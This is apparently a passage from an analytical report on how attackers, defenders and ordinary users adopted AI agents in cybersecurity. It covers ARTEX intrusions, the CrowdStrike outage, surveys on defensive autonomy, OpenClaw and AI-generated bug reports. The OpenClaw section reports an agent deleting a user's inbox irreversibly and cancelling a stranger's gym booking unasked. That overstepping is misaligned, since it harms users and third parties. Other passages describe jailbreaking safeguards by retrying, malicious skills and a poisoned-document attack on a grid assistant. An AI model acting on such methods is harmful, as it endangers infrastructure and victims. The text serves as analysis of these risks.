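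The Japanese figures are the only real count, and they show a roughly fivefold increase. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 breach reports for September, or about 10 a day. In early October there were about 52 a day. Companies in Japan have had to report such breaches since 2022, so a new reporting requirement probably doesn't explain the increase.

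But the commission counted reports, not attacks. If 200 clients of one cloud provider each reported the same attack, it would account for nearly a quarter of the 830. Companies report within days of discovering a breach, so some of the break-ins must have happened before October. *Double Trouble* describes AI as a suspected cause of many of the breaches but doesn't say how many. The count also leaves out financial companies, although Greig names Japanese financial institutions among the victims of ARTEX. The statistics that people cite as evidence of AI's effect may therefore omit the attacks most clearly linked to agents.

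The NCSC's statement is better evidence about agents because it names the software attackers used, but it gives no numbers. It also followed a more cautious assessment on 3 November, when the centre's officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but experts hadn't seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements can both be true if reports of the September attacks arrived late, or if attacks had risen sharply from a low level but by much less than discoveries of flaws. Victims may also have become better at recognising agents after officials and journalists told them which tools to look for.

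The FBI lists signs of an agent at work, including very quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found credentials. Speed alone is weak evidence, since the Slammer worm spread around the world in minutes without AI. Changing a failed request sensibly is harder for an ordinary script than acting fast. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in a victim's records, which is strong evidence that the tool was used but doesn't show how often a person stepped in.

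The details of individual cases can also be unreliable. In its November alert, the FBI wrote that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a company that sells IT management software, had enabled access to more than 2,250 of their clients' systems. Six days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) printed a version that mentions only attempted sign-ins to those systems.

Security companies have directly observed some of this automation. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to agents. CyberScoop reports that in one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and asked an agent for a way in. The agent found a flaw and exploited it within 90 minutes, without being told where to look. The break-in itself was Level 3. ThreatRoundup also describes people choosing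 the targets and supervising the agents.

The NCSC had earlier forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. The autumn attacks don't quite refute that forecast, because most of them weren't advanced. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the centre found attackers exploiting known weaknesses with tools already available to a typical attacker. The agents were faster, more thorough and cheaper than people doing the same work.

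### How well the forum studies have held up

Studies of criminal forums gave good reason to doubt that any of this would happen soon. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled criminals preferred ready-made scripts to generative AI, and they describe the reality as "prosaic". Criminals were using AI in large schemes that make a little money from each of many accounts, in click fraud, and in routine administration. From 2026 many forum members were writing software by describing it to a model, but only those who could already program got much out of it.

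The study appeared in March 2026, four months before the ARTEX release, so it could not cover what happened once agents were available as a free package. Its conclusion that AI wasn't causing widespread disruption now looks out of date for intrusions, since the NCSC, the FBI and Amazon all describe sustained use of AI by several groups.

Its account of what criminals want has held up better. People who preferred a ready-made script to a chatbot had little reason to build an agent, but ARTEX is itself ready-made. Someone more skilled has done the difficult part, as with the phishing and exploit kits. The weaknesses that agents exploited in the autumn were also old. Criminals have largely kept their dull, proven methods and found a faster way to use them.

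It is still uncertain whether unskilled people are getting good results. The FBI states that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks, and a Sysdig specialist told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills "could potentially" repeat the JadePuffer operation. The attacker in Argentina gave only rudimentary instructions, but an expert might do the same to save time, so the instructions don't show that the attacker lacked skill. Hughes and colleagues also suggest a different way for AI to increase crime. If AI puts software developers out of work, some may turn to fraud, and the forums would gain skilled people rather than better tools.

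Fraud may have changed less than hacking. *All the Pieces Matter!*, the study of the Dread forum, found that AI was slow to appear in posts about carrying out a fraud or getting the money out. When fraudsters discuss their tools, posts about AI get about as much response as other posts, so AI is apparently an ordinary subject there. Posts about AI are rare in discussions of acquisition and get a noticeably bigger response, which seems to reflect curiosity more than regular use.

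The study relies on forum posts, which can miss what thieves keep to themselves. It also covers fraud, while ARTEX is for breaking into computers. A fraudster who has to persuade a bank clerk or collect a parcel can't use a penetration-testing agent for that part.

### What attackers still need to get right

Attackers have continued to use agents that set off many alarms, which is evidence against the argument that the need for stealth would hold them back. The NCSC considers current tools easy to detect but warns that later ones may be designed for stealth. The FBI agrees that ARTEX's traffic may trigger alerts but adds that defenders have little time to respond.

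Speed can partly replace stealth. The FBI reports that some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. An analyst who reads a midnight alarm at eight in the morning is too late to stop an intruder who needs three hours, but could still stop one who needs three days. An agent that sets off alarms is therefore good enough against an organisation that checks them once a day, though it would do much worse against one that responds within minutes.

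Even state-backed groups have accepted the noise. According to Greig, Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers who used ARTEX. But known cases overstate how much noise attackers will tolerate, because defenders notice the noisy attacks. A spy agency that wants to stay inside a ministry's network for years may be avoiding autonomous agents, or using quieter ones that nobody has found.

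Attackers' tolerance for errors also depends on the stage of the attack. An attacker whose agent fails to break in loses a few dollars and can try again. Loui said that the safeguards of older models are easy to overcome, at worst by starting a new session and asking again. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that failures and hallucinations don't meaningfully constrain someone attacking thousands of targets for profit.

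JadePuffer suggests that the paper is too confident about fabrications. An attacker can't easily retry after giving a victim the wrong payment address. Suppose an agent gets the ransom instructions wrong one time in ten, and the average ransom is $50,000. The attacker then loses an average of $5,000 for each unchecked set of instructions, while a person would catch the mistake in ten minutes. An attacker who cares only about money should let the agent break in by itself but check the ransom note by hand. This would also help explain why fraudsters on Dread discuss AI much less when the subject is collecting the money.

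Some attackers are careless. Researchers told Axios that many early AI-assisted attackers left servers exposed, hid their activity badly or left their instructions to the model inside the malware. These mistakes can help investigators. The FBI's information about which models attackers prefer comes from an analysis of ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. But analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack, which makes groups harder to recognise by their tools. The risk of arrest could therefore fall for careful attackers and rise for careless ones.

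### Possible, cheap or dependable

The extortionist and the Chinese group were using agents on victims by the summer and autumn of 2025, little more than a year after researchers had shown that an agent could exploit real flaws. Both used a leading commercial model, and the Chinese group kept people involved in the important decisions. Attackers began using agents more widely about a year later, after ARTEX had appeared and cheap models had become capable enough to run it.

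Attackers don't seem to have waited for agents to become as dependable as a bank or hospital would require. JadePuffer may have made up its payment address, and the autumn's agents set off alarms wherever they went. They were dependable enough for jobs in which failure matters little, and agents probably had been for some time. In February 2026 *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* reported a best success rate of 12.5 per cent on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws in web applications. At $5 an attempt, an agent with that success rate needs $40 of computing for each break-in. Real targets are harder, but even if agents succeeded a hundred times less often, a break-in would cost $4,000, which a single moderate ransom would cover.

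Most attackers still waited about half a year longer, so reliability was probably not the obstacle. Price and convenience are better explanations. Before ARTEX, an attacker who wanted an agent usually had to bypass a commercial model's safeguards or assemble the software around an open one. Other packages existed, including HexStrike-AI and Villager, which Adkins and colleagues described in October 2025, but officials had not reported a rise after either one. ARTEX may have been easier to use, or it may have arrived when cheap models were good enough. The models improved over the same months, so the available evidence can't separate the two effects.

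Under the adoption condition, attackers' small share of the harm helps explain why they accepted such faulty tools. It doesn't explain the delay in adoption, because their share was just as small in 2024. The gain over an ordinary script and the cost of setting up an agent did change, and for most criminals the gain apparently didn't exceed the cost until the second half of 2026.

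## How defenders have adopted automation

Defenders let software act without human approval long before language-model agents existed. Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day without a person approving each decision. If one in 100,000 of those emails were genuine, the filter would wrongly block nearly 150,000 a day. Anyone who claims that responsible organisations are slow to automate has to explain why they accepted automated filtering so early.

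### Where automation came early

In 1992 the company HNC Software began selling banks a program that estimated how likely each card payment was to be fraudulent, and banks came to decline suspicious payments automatically. By the late 1990s antivirus programs were routinely isolating suspicious files, and mail servers were refusing messages from addresses on published lists of spammers. In 2004 Microsoft pressed Windows users to turn on automatic updates.

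| System | Typical mistake | How someone puts it right |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | A genuine email lands in the spam folder | The recipient moves it back |
| Antivirus | A harmless file goes into quarantine | The user restores it |
| Card-fraud blocking | An honest customer's payment fails | The customer confirms it or uses another card |
| Automatic update | A program stops working | The user removes the update |

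*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five tests for how much autonomy a security system should have: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, how much harm waiting would do, whether anyone can check the result, and how easily an attacker could manipulate the system. Early automated defenses do well on the first three tests but badly on the last, because spammers and thieves constantly probe for what gets through. Defenders automated anyway, which suggests they cared more about keeping mistakes minor and reversible than about having a system nobody could fool.

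Liability also sped up the automation of defences against card fraud. Since the 1970s, American law has limited a cardholder's loss from an unauthorised credit card charge to $50, so banks and shops have had to bear most of the rest. A bank that waited for an employee to review each payment would have paid for any thefts in the meantime.

Automatic updates come closer to the pattern the claim predicts. Home users mostly let Microsoft install them, while many large firms used Microsoft's tools to test and approve the same updates first. The firms had more to lose, since a bad update might take up a home user's evening but could stop every computer in a company on the same morning. However, large firms also run more unusual software, so an update was more likely to break something.

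### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a file describing new signs of attack for its software to detect. The file referred to 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read the wrong part of the computer's memory and crashed. Because the software ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too. CrowdStrike used a program to check such files before release, but that program was written on the false assumption that the software would supply all 21 inputs.

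CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, and many of them crashed again whenever they restarted. Someone usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Parametrix, which insures against computer outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of it. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike, which argues that their contract limits its liability to a few million dollars.

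Cautious customers could run an older version of CrowdStrike's main program, but this gave them little protection because CrowdStrike sent files of this kind to everyone at once. It did so because a description of a new attack is most useful in the first hours. But customers suffered most of the harm from a mistake, while CrowdStrike decided how fast to send the files.

Afterwards CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages and let customers decide when to receive them. It also made the software check how many inputs it has. Microsoft started changing Windows so that security software can run outside the kernel, where a fault is less likely to crash the machine. The staged release probably matters most, because if CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But waiting also gives attackers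 an extra hour to use a new method against the other 99 per cent.

None of these changes requires a person to approve each file on each machine. CrowdStrike kept about 97 per cent of its subscription business in the months after the outage, although long contracts make it hard to leave quickly. After one of the worst failures of automated defence so far, customers kept letting the software update itself and mostly demanded that its mistakes be smaller and easier to reverse.

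### What researchers build

Language-model agents for defence have much less freedom than those older systems, at least in research. In the 2026 edition of their survey, Shahriar and colleagues sorted 82 agent systems by autonomy level, leaving out those that serve both attack and defence.

| Autonomy level | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (recommends only) | 0 | 5 |
| 1 (assists an operator) | 3 | 15 |
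| 2 (acts, with approval at critical points) | 5 | 10 |
| 3 (acts end to end) | 39 (83.0%) | 5 (14.3%) |
| Total | 47 | 35 |

The gap is large, but it reflects what researchers chose to build rather than what criminals deploy. Many of the offensive agents run in sandboxes, closed test environments where nothing of value can break, so researchers don't need anyone's permission to attack a machine and have no reason to add an approval step. The defensive agents mostly assist analysts, whose employers would be affected if a server went down.

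The offensive systems also leave out much of what a criminal needs. Shahriar and colleagues found 52 papers on discovering flaws and 50 on exploiting them, but only two on staying hidden in a network over time and three on getting data out. Of the defensive papers, 27 cover detecting attacks and six cover responding to them. Researchers on both sides have concentrated on stages where they can quickly check whether the agent succeeded. Responding to an attack can mean cutting off a machine that people are using. One of the five defensive systems at Level 3 works on threat intelligence, the study of information about attackers, where a mistake doesn't disconnect anyone.

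Defensive agents can also run without people when they have their own sandbox. The final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, prohibited human help. According to Ghanem, the competing systems found 54 of 63 flaws the organisers had planted in software and wrote acceptable patches for most of them. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A bad patch lost points but didn't stop anyone's work. This suggests that the setting explains much of the autonomy gap, and that defence can run at Level 3 when mistakes are harmless.

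Some researchers try to bring the safety of a sandbox into real work. One system in the survey repairs cloud security settings by first trying each change on a copy of the customer's system, then applying only the steps that worked. Testing on a copy reduces the damage from a mistake and so lowers the reliability threshold.

### What security teams allow

Surveys show that security teams use AI widely but are much less willing to let it act alone. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 78 per cent of 536 security and IT professionals worked for organisations that used AI in their security strategy, up from 50 per cent in 2025. Of those users, 7 per cent described their AI as fully autonomous, while 54 per cent were still testing it or had deployed it only for work they could do without it. Everyone in the sample worked for an organisation that was using AI or planned to,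 so the figures for all organisations are probably lower.

Much of this use is informal. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a separate survey of 444 people who work in security monitoring, found that 79 per cent used AI or machine learning but only 36 per cent had made it part of a defined workflow. An analyst who pastes a suspicious log into a chatbot counts as a user in such a survey, though the chatbot can't act on the network.

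The security company Darktrace asked more directly about autonomy in a survey of more than 1,500 security professionals in 14 countries for its report *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Of the respondents, 14 per cent let AI act independently, including taking some steps to repair damage or contain an attack. Another 70 per cent let it act only after a person approves, and 13 per cent let it only recommend. Heads of security reported independent action more often (18 per cent) than the threat analysts who work with the tools (9 per cent).

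In a survey of 500 heads of security by Kai, another security company, 32 per cent said they allowed automated fixes without human approval (Campus Technology, *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, 2026). That is more than twice Darktrace's figure. The sample may explain part of the difference, because heads of security also gave the higher answer in Darktrace's survey. Kai's question also covered automation in general, so a script that installs updates on a schedule might count. The share that lets an AI agent act alone is probably closer to Darktrace's figure.

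Many more defenders express confidence in agents than are ready to rely on them. CIO Influence's *Adopting Agentic AI is a Priority for 87% of Security Teams* reports that 77 per cent of security professionals surveyed by the software company Ivanti were at least somewhat comfortable letting agents act without human review. In Strike48's *The State of Agentic Security 2026* (2026), 84 per cent of 100 security leaders agreed that agents should do first-line work, such as sorting alerts, but only 22 per cent were ready to automate its basic tasks. All of these companies sell security products, and several sell AI that does this work, so they benefit if defenders believe their own teams are falling behind.

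Defenders also appear to be rushing. The security company Arkose Labs found that organisations would rather deploy imperfect agents early than wait for a full evaluation, because they feared giving attackers a head start, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI puts defenders on a tighter timeline to adapt*. About half were seeing gains from AI in areas such as detecting threats and blocking bots. Arkose Labs mainly fights automated fraud on websites, where a wrong decision usually turns away only one customer, so its clients have more reason than most to accept an imperfect tool.

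Early deployment has often gone badly. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of 250 security leaders and practitioners were running AI in their security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, and 56 per cent were testing or considering it. Of the teams that had built their own AI tools, 46 per cent had scrapped or replaced them. Counting only current use would miss those attempts and make defenders look slower to start than they were.

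### The reasons they give

The main surveys asked different questions, so the percentages below show which problems people recognise but can't be used to rank them precisely. The application security figures cover the use of AI to find flaws in a company's own software.

| Reason | What respondents named |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Trust in AI's decisions, 40%; whether suppliers' tools work, 38%; false output, 34% (Bromiley) |
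| Skill | Too little knowledge to deploy AI, 54% (World Economic Forum); too little expertise in application security, 41% (Bromiley) |
| Budget | Too little money, 36% (World Economic Forum); complexity and resources in application security, 44% (Bromiley) |
| Liability | Ethical and legal concerns in application security, 42% (Bromiley) |

The second set of figures comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). In that survey, 41 per cent of respondents also named the need for a person to check AI's responses before anyone acts on them, and 39 per cent named uncertainty about risk.

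Doubts about AI's reliability come from experience. About two thirds of the people in Bromiley's survey said AI had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9 per cent said it had done so more than 20 times. The share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45 to 63 per cent in a year. The tools may not have become worse, because teams were also using them for more of their work.

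Few teams measure how accurate their AI is, which they would need to know before letting an agent act. Only 17 per cent formally tracked how often AI raised a false alarm, and 25 per cent tracked the share of real threats it caught, while 45 per cent tracked savings in time and money. A team that doesn't know how often its agent is right can't tell whether the agent is reliable enough to act without approval. It may keep an approval step the agent no longer needs, or remove the step too soon.

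Explanations might help, but the evidence is confusing. In Darktrace's survey, 74 per cent of respondents said they were limiting AI's autonomy until it could explain its output better, yet 89 per cent said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Perhaps they could read an explanation but couldn't tell whether it was true. Or perhaps "explainability" is an easy answer for people who don't want to be responsible for the agent's mistakes.

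Hardly anyone names legal liability as the main problem. When the World Economic Forum asked which security issue with generative AI worried people most, 4 per cent chose legal concerns about intellectual property and liability. In Crowley's survey, none of the senior leaders chose legal or regulatory requirements as the biggest barrier to fully using their security centre. Neither question was about agents, and both asked only for the biggest problem, so the results would miss a concern that everyone ranked third.

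The surveys also went to security staff, who are more likely to worry about outages than lawsuits. The World Economic Forum's list of hurdles to adopting AI for security did not include liability, so someone who feared being sued might have chosen "uncertainty about risk" instead. The 42 per cent figure from application security shows that legal worries can be common when a survey lists them, but the answer those respondents chose combined legal and ethical concerns.

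### Slow patches and old systems

Defenders were slow to use automation even before AI gave them new reasons for caution. CyberScoop reports that the telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the American government lists as already under attack. The organisations had fully fixed 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, which means about six weeks of exposure if attackers exploit a flaw on the day it becomes public.

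Verizon's researchers blame the decline on too many flaws and too little time. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so attackers' use of AI doesn't explain it. Kai's survey found similar delays, with 60 per cent of organisations taking more than a week to fix a critical flaw. Uncertainty about language models can't be the main reason either, because tools that install patches automatically are more than twenty years old.

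Murphy and Stone describe many of the slowest defenders as "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. Many of these firms have escaped serious attack so far, and their managers see no reason to spend more on security.

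Even well-funded companies can fail to patch known flaws. Equifax, a large American credit-reporting company, had security staff, regular audits and a senior executive in charge of security. In March 2017 it received a warning about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications. Staff began patching within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut it down at the end of July.

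An audit years earlier had recommended that Equifax use automatic patching tools and make a complete inventory of its systems. The company hadn't finished either, and it relied on employees to remember what software they were running, which even simple automation does better. The work was delayed because two executives shared responsibility for security and computer operations, their teams communicated badly, and other business goals competed with it, not because the company feared autonomous systems.

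Equifax later paid at least $380 million to compensate people whose data it had lost, but Murphy and Stone argue that companies seldom pay for the harm a breach does to outsiders. This gives careless firms a reason to adopt protective agents late, as in the earlier example of the payroll company whose clients could seldom prove their case. Bearing less of the harm can therefore slow a firm's adoption of agents for defensive work, whereas the claim predicts faster adoption.

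AI may help these organisations less than it helps well-run ones. Murphy and Stone expect AI tools for writing and checking code to become cheap and to work almost anywhere, because companies use fairly few programming languages. But an agent that tracks a company's machines or watches its network has to fit that company's own mix of old and new systems. That tailoring costs money, and the firms that need it most have the fewest people to do it. If a wave of attacks makes them all hire at once, there may not be enough specialists.

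Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, have further reasons to adopt automation slowly. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that these systems have to run continuously, operators get few chances to test changes, old equipment has to work with new, and a failure can endanger the public. An office can restart a laptop that an agent has wrongly shut down, but a treatment plant may not be able to stop its pumps while someone investigates. Many security teams also can't see all of this equipment. In Crowley's survey, only 16 per cent said they covered all their at-risk connected devices and industrial systems.

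Infrastructure operators are adopting AI despite these constraints. Thapa and colleagues write that operators are adopting generative AI and agents faster than they are developing ways to check them, and that some staff use AI tools without approval. They also describe how an assistant with no power to act could still cause an accident. In their example, an attacker corrupts a document that a power grid's AI assistant relies on, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation, and a tired operator under time pressure approves it. The assistant is formally at Level 0, but an approval step offers little protection when the approver lacks the time or information to challenge the recommendation.

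### Liability or lack of resources

The World Economic Forum found that companies with higher revenue used more AI security tools, while small companies, governments and charities lagged. Fear of liability is an unlikely explanation for this difference, because it should make the organisations with the most to lose adopt last. A lack of cybersecurity skills troubled 46 per cent of small organisations and 29 per cent of large ones. Large companies also gain more from automation because they have more machines to protect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skills or money.

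Lack of resources does much less to explain why defenders limit AI's autonomy. Most teams in Darktrace's survey already had AI that could act, but they made it wait for approval. A shortage of staff should give them a reason to remove that step, and the more time approval takes, the stronger that reason is.

Kohgadai reports that the median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day. If a person needs 20 minutes to investigate each one, that is about 33 hours of work. If an agent investigates and proposes a response, and a person takes two minutes to approve or reject it, the work falls to about three hours and 20 minutes. Letting the agent act alone would save only the remaining time, so a short-staffed team gets 90 per cent of the saving at Level 2. The approval step has little downside during the day and can prevent an expensive outage. The downside is greater at night, when an intruder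 may act faster than the person on call.

Approval mostly prevents harm to the defenders themselves. If an agent wrongly disconnects a company's order system, the company loses orders whether or not a court would hold it liable. Defenders would have a reason to supervise agents closely even without liability law. The reliability problems that security teams often cite plausibly explain the approval step, since an unreliable agent is tolerable when its mistakes do little harm, as spam filters showed. Lawsuits may make defenders more cautious, especially hospitals and utilities, but the surveys contain little direct evidence of this. Slow purchasing and internal sign-off also delay adoption.

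Penetration testers are a better comparison for the effect of incentives, because they do much the same work as criminals but have to answer for the damage. In Bromiley's survey, 61 per cent of practitioners used AI for penetration testing, up from 33 per cent a year earlier. Their most common worry, named by 52 per cent, was that automated attacks might damage working systems. A data thief using the same agent has much less reason to care about that. The survey didn't cover how many testers make their agents wait for approval, so it doesn't show how much this worry slows them down.

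## How careless but lawful users have adopted agents

Lawful users can also give the same agent the same chores with or without precautions. In early 2026, a great many people began doing this with OpenClaw, a free agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had started as a weekend project in November 2025.

### The spread of OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Users can let it read and send their email, manage their calendar, browse the web and run commands. Li reports that in late January it collected 80,000 stars within days on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had more than 260,000 by March. By late August it had about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

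Starring a program only bookmarks it, and people can install it without doing so. Counts of the copies that anyone can see from the internet come closer to measuring use. The security company Censys found more than 21,000 on 31 January, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 in late March, which is more than the number of stars OpenClaw had even in August. The reported total included more than 15,000 copies that attackers could take over through known flaws.

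These counts are better evidence of carelessness than of adoption. OpenClaw's control point, the gateway, should accept connections only from the user's own computer. If outsiders can see it, the user has usually set it up wrongly or chosen to expose it. The counts therefore miss most careful users, and they may include copies that people tried briefly and forgot.

Security failures followed quickly. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes how an attacker could take full control of early versions of OpenClaw by getting the user to click a malicious link. By February, a review of OpenClaw's marketplace for add-ons, called skills, had found 341 malicious ones, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations. The marketplace nearly doubled in size between March and July. *After the Party* (2026) found that the scanners that check skills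 caught between 22 and 61 per cent of the problems found by a reference audit.

Users could easily find advice on how to use agents carefully. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and similar topics and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. The comments under those posts contained 543 pieces of practical advice, such as giving the agent less access, isolating it from other programs and approving its actions. But following this advice makes the agent less convenient. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that users complained when the maintainers tightened its restrictions.

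Reddit users were also happier with what the agent did than with their control over it. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person posts by what the user cared about and whether the user got it. Among posts that mentioned an outcome, users got what they cared about in 68 per cent of those about completing tasks, but only 11 per cent of those about risk. People rarely post when nothing has gone wrong, so the 11 per cent figure is poor evidence of how common accidents are.

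### Harm to the user and harm to strangers

Many of these failures hurt the person who deployed the agent. A thief who takes over an exposed copy can get its owner's passwords. In February, OpenClaw irreversibly deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory who works on AI safety. When the deployer bears most of the harm, s in the adoption condition is close to 1, and deployers should be cautious according to the incentive argument. Yet thousands of people left their own files and accounts open to attack.

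A better explanation for this kind of carelessness is that people misjudge the risk. Suppose an agent saves its user $2,000 a year but has a 5 per cent chance of letting a thief take $100,000. The expected loss is $5,000, so the user should decline. A user who thinks the chance is 1 per cent expects to lose only $1,000 and goes ahead. A clear warning might change this decision, but a new liability rule would not, because the user already bears the loss.

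*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition--Affect--Conation Framework* (2026) found that people who saw more risk in OpenClaw distrusted it more and were less inclined to use it. The study measured intentions, not use, but it suggests that the earliest users were disproportionately people who saw little danger.

OpenClaw harmed someone other than its user in a case ABC News reported in August 2026. An Australian man, whom ABC called Andrew, asked the agent to book his morning gym classes, and it got around the gym's limits and booked classes months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The technology publication Information Age reports that the booking software didn't properly check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tried cancelling the place of the stranger at the top of the list, and this worked, moving Andrew from fourth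 to third. He asked the agent to put the stranger back, but it couldn't.

Andrew apparently didn't intend to harm anyone, but he had given the agent enough freedom to act on other people's bookings without asking him. The agent got him a better place in the queue but left the stranger worse off. Requiring his approval for any action that affected another customer would probably have prevented this.

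The evidence for the case is mainly Andrew's own account and his messages with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and many readers doubted his story. Australia's cyber security agency took the story seriously enough to publish a notice, which recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks and having a person approve their actions (ASD, 2026). However, the notice relies on ABC's report for the facts. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from leading laboratories usually refuse to do such things. If so, users who run older or less restricted models pose a greater risk to strangers.

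### Bug reports that volunteers have to check

Software projects often pay people who report security flaws. Language models let anyone write a convincing report without checking whether the flaw exists. If a report costs $1 to produce and has a 1-in-500 chance of earning $1,000, the sender makes an average profit of $1 per report. If each report also takes a volunteer three hours to check, volunteers spend an average of 1,500 hours for every reward the project pays, and the sender does none of that work.

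The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data with billions of installations, had this problem in 2025 and early 2026. They once received seven reports in sixteen hours. Some of the seven described real bugs, but none of the 20 reports they had received by then that year described a security flaw, according to ITPro. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had tried to make senders more careful by requiring them to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough.

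On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for security reports. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the project was getting even more reports, but that they were much better. About 15 to 16 per cent of them now identified a real security flaw, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. Nearly all showed signs of AI assistance.

This fits the incentive argument, because careless senders had less to gain once the payments ended. But the tools improved over the same months, and other projects saw a similar change in their reports, so ending the payments can't fully explain the change. Accurate reports are also a burden. In October, Stenberg noted in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each one took hours to days to assess and that few included a fix.

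Larger organisations also struggle to handle AI submissions. Google temporarily stopped paying for reports about open-source software in October because its staff couldn't keep up with automated submissions, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which low-quality AI submissions affected the biggest projects most, and their maintainers named burnout as their top concern.

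Many bad reports probably came from people pasting a chatbot's answer into a form, which is Level 0 or 1. These reports show how people behave when others have to check their work, but not that careless people give agents more autonomy. OpenClaw's maintainers have seen behavior closer to that, with some contributors using automated systems to search the project for problems and submitting hundreds of proposed changes at once.

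### Large firms and their employees

Large firms reported early interest in agents. Li cites a survey that the consulting firm PwC published in May 2025, six months before OpenClaw existed. In it, 79 per cent of 308 senior American executives said their companies were already adopting agents. In a September 2025 survey of 900 executives by Protiviti, another consulting firm, more than 68 per cent of organisations expected to have autonomous or semi-autonomous agents in their core operations by 2026.

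If these answers are accurate, large firms didn't start later than hobbyists. But "adopting" can mean just that one team is testing an agent, and neither survey measured how many agents were doing real work or how much they could do without approval. The firms that ran the surveys also both sell advice on adopting AI. The surveys are therefore weak evidence against the claim that careful users start later, and they provide no evidence about supervision.

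Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) directly studied how developers supervise agents in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 people who develop software with agents, 13 of them at large companies. They then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about how they respond when an agent asks for permission.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
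| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never allow full administrator rights | 56.1% |

Some of this inattention is reasonable. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox, where a mistake does little damage. Others were tired of being asked, and one said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

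About 31 per cent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. This is useful evidence because it compares the same people in two settings, but it is hard to explain with a simple version of the incentive argument. A developer whose agent deletes the wrong files at home usually bears the whole loss, while at work the employer bears most of it. Developers may be more careful at work because they fear blame, since a mistake there can get them fired. Work systems also usually contain more that an agent could damage.

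Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 113 people oversaw a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent overstepped its instructions, a participant had usually approved the action. An agent formally at Level 2 can therefore behave much like one at Level 3.

Employees can also use agents without telling their employer. Suppose an agent would save an accountant time she values at $5,000 a year, but has a 1 per cent chance of leaking client records at a cost of $1 million. If the firm bears that cost, its expected loss is $10,000. The accountant would at worst lose a job she values at $100,000, so her expected loss is $1,000. She has good reason to install the agent even though the firm has good reason to forbid it. Like a judgment-proof company, she would bear only part of the loss she might cause, although her employer could pay for the damage.

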